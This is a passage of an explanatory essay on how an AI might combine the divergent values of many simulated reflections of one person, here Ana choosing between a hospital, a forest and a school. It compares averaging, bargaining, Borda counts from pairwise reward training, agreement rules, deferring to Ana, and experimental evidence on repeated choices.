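The result less clearly applies to how much Ana values treating a patient. Vul and Pashler could check the guesses against a known answer. If Ana's reflection creates her values, there is no answer for the mean to be close to. Even if her present values determine the answer, nobody can check whether the mean of her runs is closer to it than a single run is. Guesses about a quantity also share a unit, such as patients per year, but the scores from two runs might not.

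### Comparing intensity between runs

Suppose the decision matters far more in the 40 hospital runs than in the others, so that the AI should multiply all the scores from those runs by some number k. The hospital's mean is then 40k and the school's is 28k + 49.5. The hospital overtakes the school when 12k > 49.5, or k > 4.125. The result would change even though each of Ana's runs still ranked the projects the same way and rated the school the same relative to the best and worst projects.

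The school wins as long as the scales of the three groups differ by no more than a factor of four, which is a fairly wide margin. But if the school scored only 10 in the 75 runs where it comes second, the forest would lead the hospital by just 42.5 to 40, and multiplying the hospital runs' scores by 1.07 would reverse the result. So the averaging rule is most sensitive to the choice of scale when there is no good compromise.

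A single run can also dominate the average. If one run in a hundred scored a statue of Ana's grandmother at 10,000 and the other 99 scored it at 0, the statue's mean would be 100, higher than the school's. An AI would need a reason to believe that the simulated Ana in that run really cared so much more, or a scale that prevented such scores.

Even though all the runs start from the same brain, the AI may struggle to compare how intensely they value things. It could use something every run values as a yardstick, but MacAskill and colleagues show how this can fail. Suppose one run becomes a utilitarian, who adds up well-being, and another becomes a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to people who have had less of it. Both think that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, so the AI might set the value of saving one life equal on both scales.

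Suppose a drug would give someone nine more years of life, well-being equals years lived, and the prioritarian counts the square root of each person's total. For someone who has lived 16 years, the utilitarian's gain is 9 and the prioritarian's is √25 − √16, or 1. For someone who has lived 64 years, the gains are 9 and √73 − √64, or about 0.54. So one prioritarian point is worth 9 utilitarian points if the AI treats the two gains as equal for the younger person, and about 17 if it does so for the older one.

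Choice frequencies can't determine the scale either. In a logit model, the chance of choosing one option over another depends on the difference in value divided by the noise level. A difference of 2 with a noise level of 1 gives an 88% chance of choosing the better option, and so does a difference of 20 with a noise level of 10. Strong preferences with a lot of noise therefore produce the same choice frequencies as weak preferences with little noise. The zero point is just as arbitrary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, explains that pairwise comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so researchers have to impose a normalisation or use the rewards only to rank responses.

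If each run has a fixed utility function and no noise, its choices reveal even less. Multiplying a run's utilities by five doesn't change what it would choose from any menu, including a menu of lotteries. Its choices between lotteries show how strong its preferences are relative to each other, but not relative to another run's preferences.

### Putting the runs on a common scale

Ana's table already uses a common scale, since every run gives its best project 100 and its worst 0. *CEV-inspired models*, a discussion on LessWrong, suggests a similar scale for combining people's wishes, where each person's utility would be 1 if the AI did exactly what they wanted and 0 if it worked entirely against them. With scores from 0 to 100, one run in a hundred can add at most one point to a project's mean, so the statue would no longer win.

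The drawback is that options nobody wants can change the result. In a commenter's example, Alice and Bob both like cookies, but Bob also hates whippings. His hatred of whippings takes up most of his scale, so cookies count for less, and Alice gets more of them than Bob even if nobody is ever whipped.

The same could happen to Ana. Suppose someone adds a rubbish tip to the list of projects. In the hospital runs, the simulated Ana considers it exactly as bad as the forest, but in the other runs she considers it so bad that all three original projects score at least 90 on those runs' new scales.

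| | Hospital | Forest | School | Rubbish tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 runs | 100 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 35 runs | 90 | 100 | 97 | 0 |
| 25 runs | 90 | 93 | 100 | 0 |
| Mean | 94 | 58.25 | 86.95 | 0 |

The hospital now wins, even though no run would choose the tip and no run has changed its ranking of the other projects. Another commenter suggests first removing any option that is worse for everyone than some alternative, and then setting the scales. Every run prefers the school to the tip, so this would remove the tip and the school would win again.

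A common range also gives more influence to views that sort options into two extremes. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Sophie has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion people living in agony, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If the worst options on both theories must have the same score, a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Sophie would have to tell the truth to a murderer at her door, even if her family died as a result.

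They propose equalising variance instead, so that every theory's scores have the same spread around their mean. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence on a decision, so they measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from being equal. That distance is the standard deviation. They therefore give theories equal influence by dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation. They also subtract the mean score, which doesn't affect the choice.

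In Ana's table, the standard deviation of the three projects' scores is about 41.9 in every run. Equalising the variance divides every score by the same number, so the school stays ahead, with a mean of 0.58 against −0.26 for the forest and −0.32 for the hospital.

But the variance depends on how the AI lists the options. In one of the book's examples, two theories each have a variance of 54 across four options. If one option splits into two identical versions, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so the theories no longer have equal influence. MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving each option a size and dividing that size when the option splits. This works for exact copies, but if Ana's runs produced a long list of overlapping proposals, someone would still have to decide the size of each.

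Response times might provide some of the missing information. In the drift diffusion model, halving the drift and doubling the threshold leaves the choice frequencies unchanged but makes decisions take about four times as long. An AI could have each run make many small choices and use the timing to estimate how strongly that run prefers one option to another.

This estimate would still be in units of noise, so it would allow comparisons only between runs whose judgments were equally noisy. A simulated Ana who had become more easily distracted would seem to care less about everything. The number of steps might also depend more on how the simulator works than on how Ana thinks.

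### Bargaining between runs

Another approach is to imagine the runs negotiating. In the solution proposed by the mathematician John Nash, the parties choose the option or lottery with the highest product of gains, where a gain is the improvement over what a party would get if the talks failed. For Ana, we can raise each group's gain to the power of its share of the runs and maximise

(gain of hospital runs)^0.40 × (gain of forest runs)^0.35 × (gain of school runs)^0.25

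If all the hospital runs' scores are five times as large, every product is larger by the same factor, so the result stays the same. The AI therefore doesn't need to compare intensity between runs.

Suppose that failure of the talks would be worth 0 to every run. The hospital and the forest then each have a product of zero, because the forest runs gain nothing from the hospital and the hospital runs gain nothing from the forest. The school has a product of about 76.5, which no lottery exceeds. The school also wins if the AI would draw a run at random when the talks failed.

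However, if the school scored only 10 in the 75 runs where it comes second, and failure were still worth 0, the bargain would be a lottery with about a 38% chance of choosing the hospital, 45% the forest and 17% the school. Without a good compromise, Ana's money would again depend on a random draw. The result can also depend on what happens if the talks fail. If the fallback were a random draw, a run with cruel preferences would gain bargaining power, because its choice might be drawn.

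Nash also assumed that removing an option nobody was going to choose can't change the agreement. *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining* (2023) questions this with an example in which a middle option is a fair compromise between two people's favourites. If one of the favourites becomes unavailable, the middle option is no longer a compromise, but Nash's solution still selects it. An alternative solution by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky drops the assumption and gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

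These solutions describe what the parties should agree on, but a simulated negotiation might end differently. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) trained moral theories to compete for control of an agent by casting votes. The agent could push a man in front of a trolley, flip a switch, or do nothing. Flipping the switch was a compromise between utilitarianism and a theory that counted only harms the agent caused. The agent never flipped it, because each theory had learned to counter the other's votes, and whichever had slightly more credence got its way completely. The agent did reach compromises when the theories trained against an unknown opponent. So even if Ana's runs all ranked the school first or second, having them compete by voting might not result in the school being chosen.

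### What training on comparisons does

An AI could train a reward model on pairwise comparisons, as chatbot developers do, instead of collecting scores. It would repeatedly pick a run and a pair of projects and record which project the simulated person prefers in that run. It would then fit one score per project under the Luce rule.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what such scores represent when the answers depend on something missing from the data, which it calls hidden context. This could be the identity of the person answering, the day of the week, or random errors in one person's judgment. In Ana's case, the hidden context is which run gave the answer.

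They proved that the scores rank options by Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's Borda count here is the sum of its chances of beating each of the others. For Ana, the counts are:

| | Beats hospital | Beats forest | Beats school | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | – | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Forest | 0.60 | – | 0.35 | 0.95 |
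| School | 0.60 | 0.65 | – | 1.25 |

The proof is short. Let p(x, y) be the share of comparisons in which x beats y, and let r be the fitted scores. Setting the derivative of the likelihood to zero for each option x gives

sum of p(x, y) over all other y = sum of 1/(1 + exp(r(y) − r(x))) over all other y

The left side is x's Borda count. The right side is the sum of the model's predicted probabilities that x beats each rival, and this sum is always larger for an option with a higher score. The scores and the Borda counts therefore rank the options in the same order. Maura-Rivero and colleagues later published their own version of the proof.

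Pairwise training would therefore lead the AI to choose the school, although the hospital is the most common first choice. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda count when moral theories only rank options. In their example, a judge gives 35% credence to a theory that ranks a guilty verdict first, a retrial second and an innocent verdict third. The judge gives 34% to a theory that ranks them retrial, innocent, guilty, and 31% to one that ranks them innocent, retrial, guilty. The theory with the most credence ranks the guilty verdict first, but the retrial is first or second in every theory's ranking and has the highest Borda count.

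The Borda count and the mean score put Ana's projects in the same order, but the two methods can differ. If the school scored 10 instead of 70 in the 75 runs where it comes second, the averaging rule would select the forest, but the Borda count would still favour the school, because the ranking within each run would not change. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two orders agree if the variation is independent and has the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every option, but Ana's table doesn't meet this condition.

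One of their simulations shows how much the ranking from pairwise training can differ from the ranking by expected value. Every option is a number between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its number. An option of 0.8 or more is equally likely to be worth twice its number or nothing. Option 0.9 therefore has a higher expected value than option 0.7. But option 0.7 beats a randomly chosen rival 80% of the time, and option 0.9 only 50% of the time, so pairwise training ranks 0.7 higher.

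In another of their examples, an AI helps students apply to college, and most of its users are too well off to qualify for a grant for low-income students. These users slightly prefer not to read about the grant, while the minority who could get it benefit enormously from reading about it. Pairwise training would lead the AI to mention the grant less often, because this training counts a slight preference as much as a strong one. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to extreme preferences could also be dangerous, as Ana's statue run suggests.

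Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the order of the mean scores, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows why by making a few people's preferences much stronger and everyone else indifferent, while keeping the mean scores the same. The more extreme this becomes, the closer the comparisons get to coin tosses.

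Borda counts can also miss a good compromise. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which one strategy comes second on every question and has the highest total utility, but another wins the Borda count by coming first on most questions. Suppose two thirds of Ana's runs scored the hospital at 100, the school at 95 and the forest at 0, and the rest scored the forest at 100, the school at 50 and the hospital at 0. The school would have the highest mean, at 80 against 67 for the hospital, but the hospital would win the Borda count by 1.33 to 1.00.

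*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that the Borda winner may lose a head-to-head majority vote to another option. If 51 runs ranked the hospital first, the school second and the forest third, and 49 ranked the school first, the forest second and the hospital third, most runs would prefer the hospital to the school, but the school would have the higher average Borda score, at 1.49 against 1.02. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), later work found that training does respect pairwise majorities if only one person labels each comparison.

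*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that always choosing the Borda winner hides the lack of agreement when no option beats all the others. It also shows that training selects that winner only when there is no penalty for moving away from the chatbot's earlier policy. Halpern and colleagues add that the Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores. Real reward models learn from a small sample and have to generalise to new questions.

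The result also depends on which options the AI compares. Suppose it adds two hospital plans that rank just below the original in every run. The original beats both every time, so its Borda count rises from 0.80 to 2.80. The school beats each in only 60% of runs, so its count rises from 1.25 to 2.45, and the original hospital plan wins. Giving options sizes would prevent this, but ordinary training doesn't do that, so a reward model's ranking can depend on how many weak versions of an option appear in its data.

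Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single one. They tested this on a public dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The training data didn't show which criterion people had used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A model that learned a range of scores, and rated each answer by a value near the bottom of its range, made this mistake 13% of the time. It was slightly less accurate at recognising helpful answers (66% against 68%).

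## Acting only where the runs agree

Rating each answer by a score near the bottom of its range makes an AI more cautious. The agreement rule is more cautious still, because the AI waits or asks Ana unless nearly all her runs agree. One strange run, such as the one in which she wants a statue or the one in which she wants to ruin her sister, isn't enough to make the AI act. If an action ranks above the alternative in every run, the AI also doesn't need to know why the runs differ or whether a point means the same in each.

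### More agreement for "do" than for "don't"

In 2004, Yudkowsky's own answer to spread was to leave options open. He wrote that the AI should wait for people's decision when nobody can predict how their wishes will develop. He said separately that an AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated person. If reflection could settle at several end points, or attractors, the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself". A satisficing avenue is a course that is good enough, even if it isn't the best. For Ana, it might be an option to buy land that would suit either a hospital or a school.

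Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require more agreement before making something happen than before preventing it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Steering towards one narrow set of futures closes off far more possibilities than ruling one out. If 20 of Ana's runs thought that selling her grandmother's house would be a terrible mistake, the AI should probably not sell it, even though 80 runs were in favour.

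A young AI should not guess when the disorder becomes too great. In Yudkowsky's design, it leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way, so that any failure is visible and safe.

Later in the same essay, he reclassified the rules about coherence and influence as provisional. He had been confusing the AI's starting design with the kind of world he would like to live in, and he now put these rules in the second category. He worried that they could "require unrealistic unanimity to leap to better meta-rules". For example, if the simulated Ana favored replacing the agreement rule with the averaging rule in 80 runs, but a change needed 95, the AI would have to keep a rule that she rejected in most runs. The designers could avoid this by letting the real Ana change the rule herself.

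### An option she never chooses

Economists have a stricter version of the same idea. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to judge what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent, without guessing at their true preferences. They count x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

Their method separates the options from what they call ancillary conditions. These are features of a situation, such as the order in which a menu lists the options, that can affect a choice but that a planner would ignore in judging the result. In Ana's case, the seed, the order of the arguments and her mood could count as ancillary conditions. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if the person maximises one utility function under each condition, and any menu can occur under any condition, then x is better than y exactly when x scores higher on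 all of those functions.

This relation never forms a cycle. If Ana chooses a project from a list under at least one condition, no other project on that list counts as better. Bernheim and Rangel show that no other relation with this property settles more comparisons.

The relation doesn't rank any of Ana's three projects above another, because each is the favourite in some runs. It does exclude the rubbish tip, because the tip would not be chosen in any run if the school were available.

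An option can also survive without ever being chosen from the full list. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who prefers strawberry jam to any single alternative, but buys nothing when the shop offers thirty flavours. Buying nothing may be best for the shopper, or thirty flavours might be overwhelming and strawberry would be better. Similarly, if a simulated Ana is given thirty proposals and leaves the money in the bank, the AI should not assume that she prefers the bank to each proposal.

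Requiring unanimity is a problem if choices are partly random. *Time will tell* (2018) points out that most work of this kind assumes they aren't. Suppose Ana prefers the school to a smaller version of it, but makes a mistake in 1% of runs. The chance that she makes a mistake in at least one of 100 runs is 63%, and in at least one of 1,000 runs it is almost 100%. Running more simulations would therefore make the AI less able to draw conclusions about what she prefers.

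The agreement rule avoids this by requiring nearly all the runs to agree, but it no longer guarantees that the preferences won't form a circle. With a 95% threshold, a circle needs at least 20 options. Suppose 20 equal groups of runs rank 20 projects in the same circular order, with each group starting from a different project. Each project then beats the next in 95% of runs, and the last beats the first in 95% too.

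### Best in some runs, acceptable in all

Bernheim and Rangel's relation leaves some pairs of options unranked. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) says that many experts see nothing irrational in a person whose own preferences have such gaps, and describes this idea as even more appealing when choices are random. A gap differs from indifference. If Ana were indifferent between the hospital and the forest, one extra tree would make her prefer the forest, but it may not if she can't compare the two.

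A set of utility functions can represent these gaps. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) describe two ways to choose among options using such a set. The first keeps every option that no other option beats on all the functions, and the second keeps only options that are best on at least one function. The table shows the results of applying these two rules and two versions of the agreement rule to Ana's projects, with and without the 25 runs that favour the school.

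| Test | All 100 runs | Without the 25 school runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best in every run | None | None |
| Best in at least one run | Hospital, forest, school | Hospital, forest |
| No rival scores higher in every run | Hospital, forest, school | Hospital, forest, school |
| Scores at least 70 in every run | School | School |

If the AI kept only the top choice from each run, it would discard the school in the right-hand column, even though that school scores 70 in all the remaining runs and each of the other schools scores 0 in some of them. So an AI that looks for agreement should consider what the simulated person in each run could accept, as well as what they want most.

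### Letting a run decline to choose

The AI may have created some of the disagreement between runs by making every run name a favourite. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has to choose between two options she can't compare will look like someone who makes random errors, because she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Chatbot developers force the same kind of choice when they ask people which of two answers is better and don't accept "I can't say".

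Something similar happens when options are comparable but close in value. In one of their models, a person can tell two options apart only if their values differ by more than σ, and otherwise declines to choose. If she has to choose anyway, she does so as in Thurstone's model, with noise of standard deviation σ added to each option's value. When the values differ by half of σ, she picks the worse option 36% of the time.

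*Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) allows the probabilities of choosing the options on a menu to add up to less than 1, with the remainder being the chance that the person avoids or delays the choice. Ana's shares might then be 20% for the hospital, 15% for the forest, 15% for the school and 50% undecided, which would give the AI a much better reason to wait than shares of 40%, 35% and 25% would.

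McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested what happens when people can decline to choose. They asked 122 people which of two patients should receive a kidney in each of 15 hypothetical cases. Sixty had to name a patient. The other 62 could also answer "flip a coin", and did so 30% of the time.

When people had to choose, they picked the more popular patient 83% of the time. If those who wanted to flip a coin had guessed when they couldn't, splitting each coin-flip answer equally between the patients should have given about the same figure, but it gave 77%. Leaving out the coin flips gave 89%. So neither way of treating indecision predicted people's forced choices.

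In some comparisons, the patients were the same except that one had three alcoholic drinks a week and the other had four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but when they could flip a coin instead, most of them did. This matters for the agreement rule because if Ana's runs have to name a favourite, 95 of them might name the same one for a trivial reason. The AI would mistake this for strong agreement, even though most of the simulated Anas would rather not have chosen.

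People also had different reasons for declining. McElfresh and colleagues gave each person in a new group 40 more comparisons, and fitted several models to the 106 who sometimes chose the coin. The model that fit best for 29 people has them flip a coin when the options are close in value. For 22, the best model has them flip when both options are good, and for 8, when both are bad. Oddly, 11 people seemed to flip when the options were far apart in value. A neural network did best for another 30, but it doesn't explain why they flipped. These labels are rough, because each person gave only 20 answers for fitting and 20 for testing.

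An AI should respond differently depending on why a simulated Ana declines to choose between two projects. If she declines because both are good, either will probably do. If both are bad, the AI should look for a third. If they are close in value, more facts might show which is better, or the difference might be too small to be worth the research.

### When doing nothing is the worst option

A common complaint is that an AI which needs near-unanimity may be unable to do anything. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their relation can leave much unsettled when a person's choices conflict severely.

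Real choices may conflict less than theory allows. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, applied two approaches of this kind to standard laboratory and field data and found that there was usually little ambiguity about what a person should get from each menu. An earlier version of the paper reports that Bernheim and Rangel's method gives tight predictions for most patterns of choice that people produced, even though it gives no clear guidance for most patterns possible in theory. But these data record what people chose, and long reflections that take a person far from where she started could conflict more.

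The complaint is more serious when waiting is itself harmful. If Ana's list had a fourth option, leaving the money in the bank for ever, and every run ranked it last, her runs would all agree that the AI should fund something. An AI that kept waiting because they disagreed about what to fund would be choosing the option they all ranked last.

This case also weakens the asymmetry between "do" and "don't", which depends on inaction leaving things roughly as they are. If the money will go to the tax office on Friday, refusing to fund a project is a decision to pay the tax office. The AI should treat waiting as one more option and have every run score it.

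How long the AI should wait then depends on what Ana would gain. Suppose it can either fund the school today, which nobody could undo, or give Ana a year to do her own research. Building prices rise in the meantime, so waiting lowers the score of whatever she picks by c points. Funding the school today scores 77.5 on average across the runs. If Ana reaches a conclusion and sticks to it, she gets a project that she scores at 100, so waiting scores 100 − c. The AI should wait if c is less than 22.5.

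If the school scored only 10 in the 75 runs where it comes second, the forest would be the best project today, at 42.5, and waiting would be worthwhile as long as it lost no more than 57.5 points. Waiting is therefore most valuable when no project is a good compromise.

Waiting is less valuable when the AI can undo its choice. Suppose the AI could rent a building, open the school now and, if Ana would want a different project, close it after a year and lose 8 points. She would want a different project in 75% of cases, so the average loss would be 6 points and acting now would be worth 94. If waiting meant losing 10 points, it would be worth only 90. The AI should open the school now if it can close it later, and wait if it can't.

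### Where to set the bar

Ana's table gives no basis for setting "nearly all" at 90 runs rather than 99, or for accepting a score of 70 but not 69. Chance also affects whether a project near the threshold passes. If the true probability that a run accepts a project is 94%, the AI will still see at least 95 acceptances in about 44% of batches of 100 runs.

One way to choose the bar is to look at the stakes. Suppose that acting gains g points in runs that accept the project and loses L points in runs that reject it. If a share ε of runs reject it, acting is better than leaving things alone when

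(1 − ε)g > εL, or ε < g/(g + L)

If the loss would be 19 times the gain, the AI should act only when fewer than 5% of runs object. If the loss and gain are equal, a bare majority is enough. This would also justify requiring more agreement before irreversible actions. But to use the formula, the AI has to compare how much different runs gain and lose, so it is in effect following the averaging rule. Someone who adopted the agreement rule to avoid those comparisons can't use them to choose the threshold.

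*Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) suggests a way to avoid a fixed threshold. It measures how well each utility function that might describe a person fits that person's past choices. It counts x as robustly preferred to y if there is some level of fit beyond which every function ranks x at least as high as y. Ana's AI could measure how well each run fits what she has done with money, and act if all the runs above some level of fit agreed.

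Nobody has to choose the level in advance, but the AI's actions then depend entirely on the best-fitting functions. If run 17 fits Ana's past purchases slightly better than any other run, the AI has to follow run 17. Those purchases may also be a poor guide to which of her reflections is best, since the point of reflecting was to improve on them.

Under a more modest standard, a run counts as acceptance if the simulated person would rather have the project than have the AI keep waiting. This comparison needs no common scale across runs and removes the arbitrary cutoff of 70, though the share of runs that must agree is still a matter of judgment.

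### Asking Ana

When the runs disagree, asking Ana seems the obvious choice. Benavoli and colleagues study a robot that can act at once, do nothing or defer to a human, who may switch it off. They prove that if the human is perfectly rational, the robot is always willing to defer. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will defer only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what the human wants.

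In a simple version, a project would be either v points better or v points worse for Ana than doing nothing. The AI thinks it is better with probability p, and Ana misjudges it with probability q. The expected gains are:

- Acting at once: (2p − 1)v
- Doing nothing: 0
- Asking Ana: (p − q)v

Asking is better than acting when q is less than 1 − p, that is, when Ana is less likely to be wrong than the AI is. If the AI is 80% sure and Ana is wrong 10% of the time, asking gains 0.7v and acting gains 0.6v. If Ana is wrong 30% of the time, asking gains only 0.5v, so acting is better.

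This calculation works only if there is a fact that Ana can be right or wrong about. If there isn't, her answer may be one more draw from the same distribution, affected by the weather and by which project the AI mentions first. Bernheim and Rangel raise this problem for what they call meta-choices, in which a person chooses between her own conflicting choices. A meta-choice is another choice made under its own conditions, so adding it to the evidence can create more conflict but never less. Letting it overrule the others would need a justification, and so would relying on a further choice to decide whether it should.

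The answer would be worth little if Ana soon changed her mind. Suppose that after the AI builds what she asks for, her preferences come from the table again, independently of what she said. The average score is then 50.25, the same as under the sampling rule, which is much worse than the 77.5 for funding the school without asking. If she sticks to her answer, the score is 100. Let r be the chance that she sticks to it, and suppose asking costs 5 points in delay. Asking is better than funding the school when

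100r + 50.25(1 − r) − 5 > 77.5

which means that r must be above about 65%. So the objection is right if Ana's answer is a passing mood, and wrong if giving it settles the matter for her.

### Deciding instead of discovering

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a person's values may not already exist for them to discover. He criticises the view that what is valuable for Ana is whatever some idealised version of her would value, and that her task is to work out what that is. Ana might reach different values depending on how she reflects, and full information doesn't tell her how to resolve a conflict between things she values for their own sake. She may eventually have to decide what to care about, and no simulated version of her can make that decision correct in advance.

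Carlsmith thinks idealised selves can still be useful as advisers, whom a person can choose to trust or ignore. They may agree on some things even if they disagree on most. He suggests that hardly any of them would devote their resources to eating bricks, so doing that really would be a mistake. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere and see how his actions affect other people. If it told him "don't", he says, he would be inclined to listen.

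Carlsmith goes further than the agreement rule by allowing a person to reject even a unanimous result. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self, even if every reasonable way of idealising him led there. By the same reasoning, Ana could still say no to the school if all 100 of her runs chose it.

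If no answer counts as right, Ana seems to be picking arbitrarily, and it is hard to say what makes her decision better than a coin toss. Carlsmith admits that he has no full answer, but notes that people facing such choices aren't indifferent between the options, as they would be between two identical tins of soup. Such choices also change what happens next. Once Ana has chosen the forest, she may learn about trees, make friends with foresters and come to care about the place, which makes her more likely to stick to her answer.

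If Carlsmith is right, an AI can't make this decision for her. It can simulate a hundred decisions, but none of them commits her, and she is the one who will live with the result. Its job is to help her decide well. It can drop the projects rejected in nearly every run and show her the best reasons the runs produced for each of the others. It should let her say that she can't choose, and ask why. It should also vary the order in which it presents the projects, because always starting with the hospital could lead her to choose it.

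Yudkowsky thought that in everyday life, people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes further than the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer. But Yudkowsky didn't think this rule was enough for a very powerful AI, and he denied that a genie would help Fred by warning him about a fatal wish and then granting it. Ana's AI can take her word on a hospital or a forest, since both are reasonable things to want. It should be slower to act if she asks for something that she judges to be a disaster in nearly all her runs.

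Ana may also be ill or unreachable when the deadline comes. The AI could prepare by telling her early that it will fund the school on a certain date unless she objects. If she never replies, she gets a project that was acceptable in every run, although she has not chosen it.

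## What happens when people are asked the same question again

If Ana replies, the AI could ask her the same question a week later and see whether she gives the same answer. Economists and psychologists have done this with volunteers for decades, mostly using gambles and, more recently, moral choices. The results bear on which rule the AI should follow, since the mode rule makes sense if people's answers differ because of mistakes, while a random draw makes sense if their preferences change or they want a mixture.

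### The same gamble, far apart and in a row

In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky reported an experiment in which people faced the same ten pairs of gambles 20 times each, with other gambles in between to disguise the repetition. Many of them didn't always pick the same gamble from a given pair. Several other researchers, including John Hey and Chris Orme in 1994, have found similar variation.

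The experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva separates the explanations better. In 2013, they asked 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, ten questions, each a choice between two lotteries decided by a simulated four-sided die. In three questions, one lottery paid at least as much as the other on every roll. In three more, one was clearly better but not on every roll. The last four were hard. In one of these, the first lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces of the die and 77 on the fourth, while the other paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar.

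The students first answered each question three times, far apart and without warning. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, and the instructions told them about the repetition. Agranov and Ortoleva paid for only one randomly chosen round, so nobody could gain by spreading bets over several rounds. This is the share of students who changed their answer at least once:

| Type of question | Far apart, no warning | In a row, with warning |
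|---|---|---|
| One lottery at least as good on every roll | 6% | 0% |
| One lottery clearly better | 3% | 6% |
| Hard | 90% | 70% |
| Any question | 90% | 71% |

Sixty-one percent of the students varied their answers both when the repetitions were far apart and when they came in a row, which fits only the deliberate randomisation model. Another 23% varied their answers only when the repetitions were far apart, as they would if their tastes changed or they made mistakes. The answers of 6% never varied.

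Response times support this reading. When the repetitions came in a row, students took a median of 7 seconds to answer a hard question the first time and 2 seconds for each repeat. They repeated their answers to the easiest questions just as fast, so 2 seconds is roughly the time it takes to move a mouse, and the students apparently weren't weighing the lotteries again.

Agranov and Ortoleva also asked the students why their answers had varied. Among the 52 who gave different answers when a question was repeated in a row, and whose explanations two coders classified the same way, 79% said they had done it on purpose, 12% said they had changed their minds, and nobody called it a mistake. Most of those who did it on purpose mentioned hedging or diversifying. One wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try."

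How hard a question is depends on more than how close the lotteries are in value. In one of the simplest questions, the lotteries differed by only half a token on average, and 6% of students changed their answers when the repetitions were far apart. In the hard question with the 38s and 94s, the lotteries differed by 7.25 tokens, and 39% changed their answers. These results count against the drift diffusion model, which predicts the most variation when two options are almost equally good, and against the idea that students varied because they were indifferent.

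Another possibility is that people discover what they want by answering. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* argues that, if so, researchers should repeat questions more often when studying preferences, even when repetition gives people no new information. The AI would then have a reason to trust later answers over earlier ones. But Agranov and Ortoleva's students were still changing their answers late in the session, when learning should have made those answers consistent.

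Random utility could still explain these answers if people's tastes changed within seconds, but random expected utility can't explain why anyone would pay to decide by coin toss. Agranov and Ortoleva let students do this for one token, worth five cents, and 29% did so at least once, again mostly on hard questions.

These results favour the sampling rule, at least for people who want a mixture. If Ana would like a 60–40 lottery between the forest and the hospital, the AI can give her one by drawing a run at random, but not by always funding the forest. The results also suggest that the choice of rule matters only when the question is hard. If one project had been better in every respect, nearly all of Ana's runs would probably have chosen it, and the four rules would have led to the same decision.

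The students chose between the two lotteries three times, though, so they could try each one. Ana makes her bequest only once, so a wish to try each option doesn't apply to her decision. The 29% who paid for the coin flip may therefore be a better guide than the 71% who varied their answers, even if the 29% leaves out people who randomised in their heads.

### Higher stakes and other people's money

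Agranov and Ortoleva ran three shorter experiments to see whether people change their answers only when choosing between small gambles. In each experiment, they asked one question three times in a row and told participants beforehand that they would repeat it.

With stakes ten times as high, 13 of 26 students at the California Institute of Technology changed their answer when asked again to choose between the same lotteries. The prizes went up to $45, and the session lasted 15 minutes. When 47 students chose repeatedly between getting $12 today and $10 in two weeks, or $3 today and $22 in two weeks, 16 of them did not always give the same answer.

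The remaining experiment is the most like Ana's bequest, because some of the money went to other people. Students could either split the money equally, with $13 each for themselves and two others, or take $17 and give one person $27 and the other $1. Of the 57 students, 24 didn't always choose the same split. As with the hospital and the forest, each option served a value that the other didn't.

Similar behaviour occurs outside the laboratory. Agranov and Ortoleva describe a study of university admissions in Germany, where applicants had to submit several rankings of the same universities at the same time, and only one ranking would count. A significant share submitted rankings that contradicted each other, even when they had no strategic reason to.

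People may also still want to randomise when the options change quite a lot. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva gave people a list of choices in which one option stayed the same and the other varied from row to row. In every row, people could pick either option or randomise. Most of them randomised in most of the questions, over ranges of value that Agranov and Ortoleva call "very large". If Ana is like them, she will still want a mixture after a few trees are added to the forest. We would expect this if she can't compare the projects, and it gives the AI a reason to ask her instead of treating a small lead in the count as decisive.

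### Mixing in a bad option

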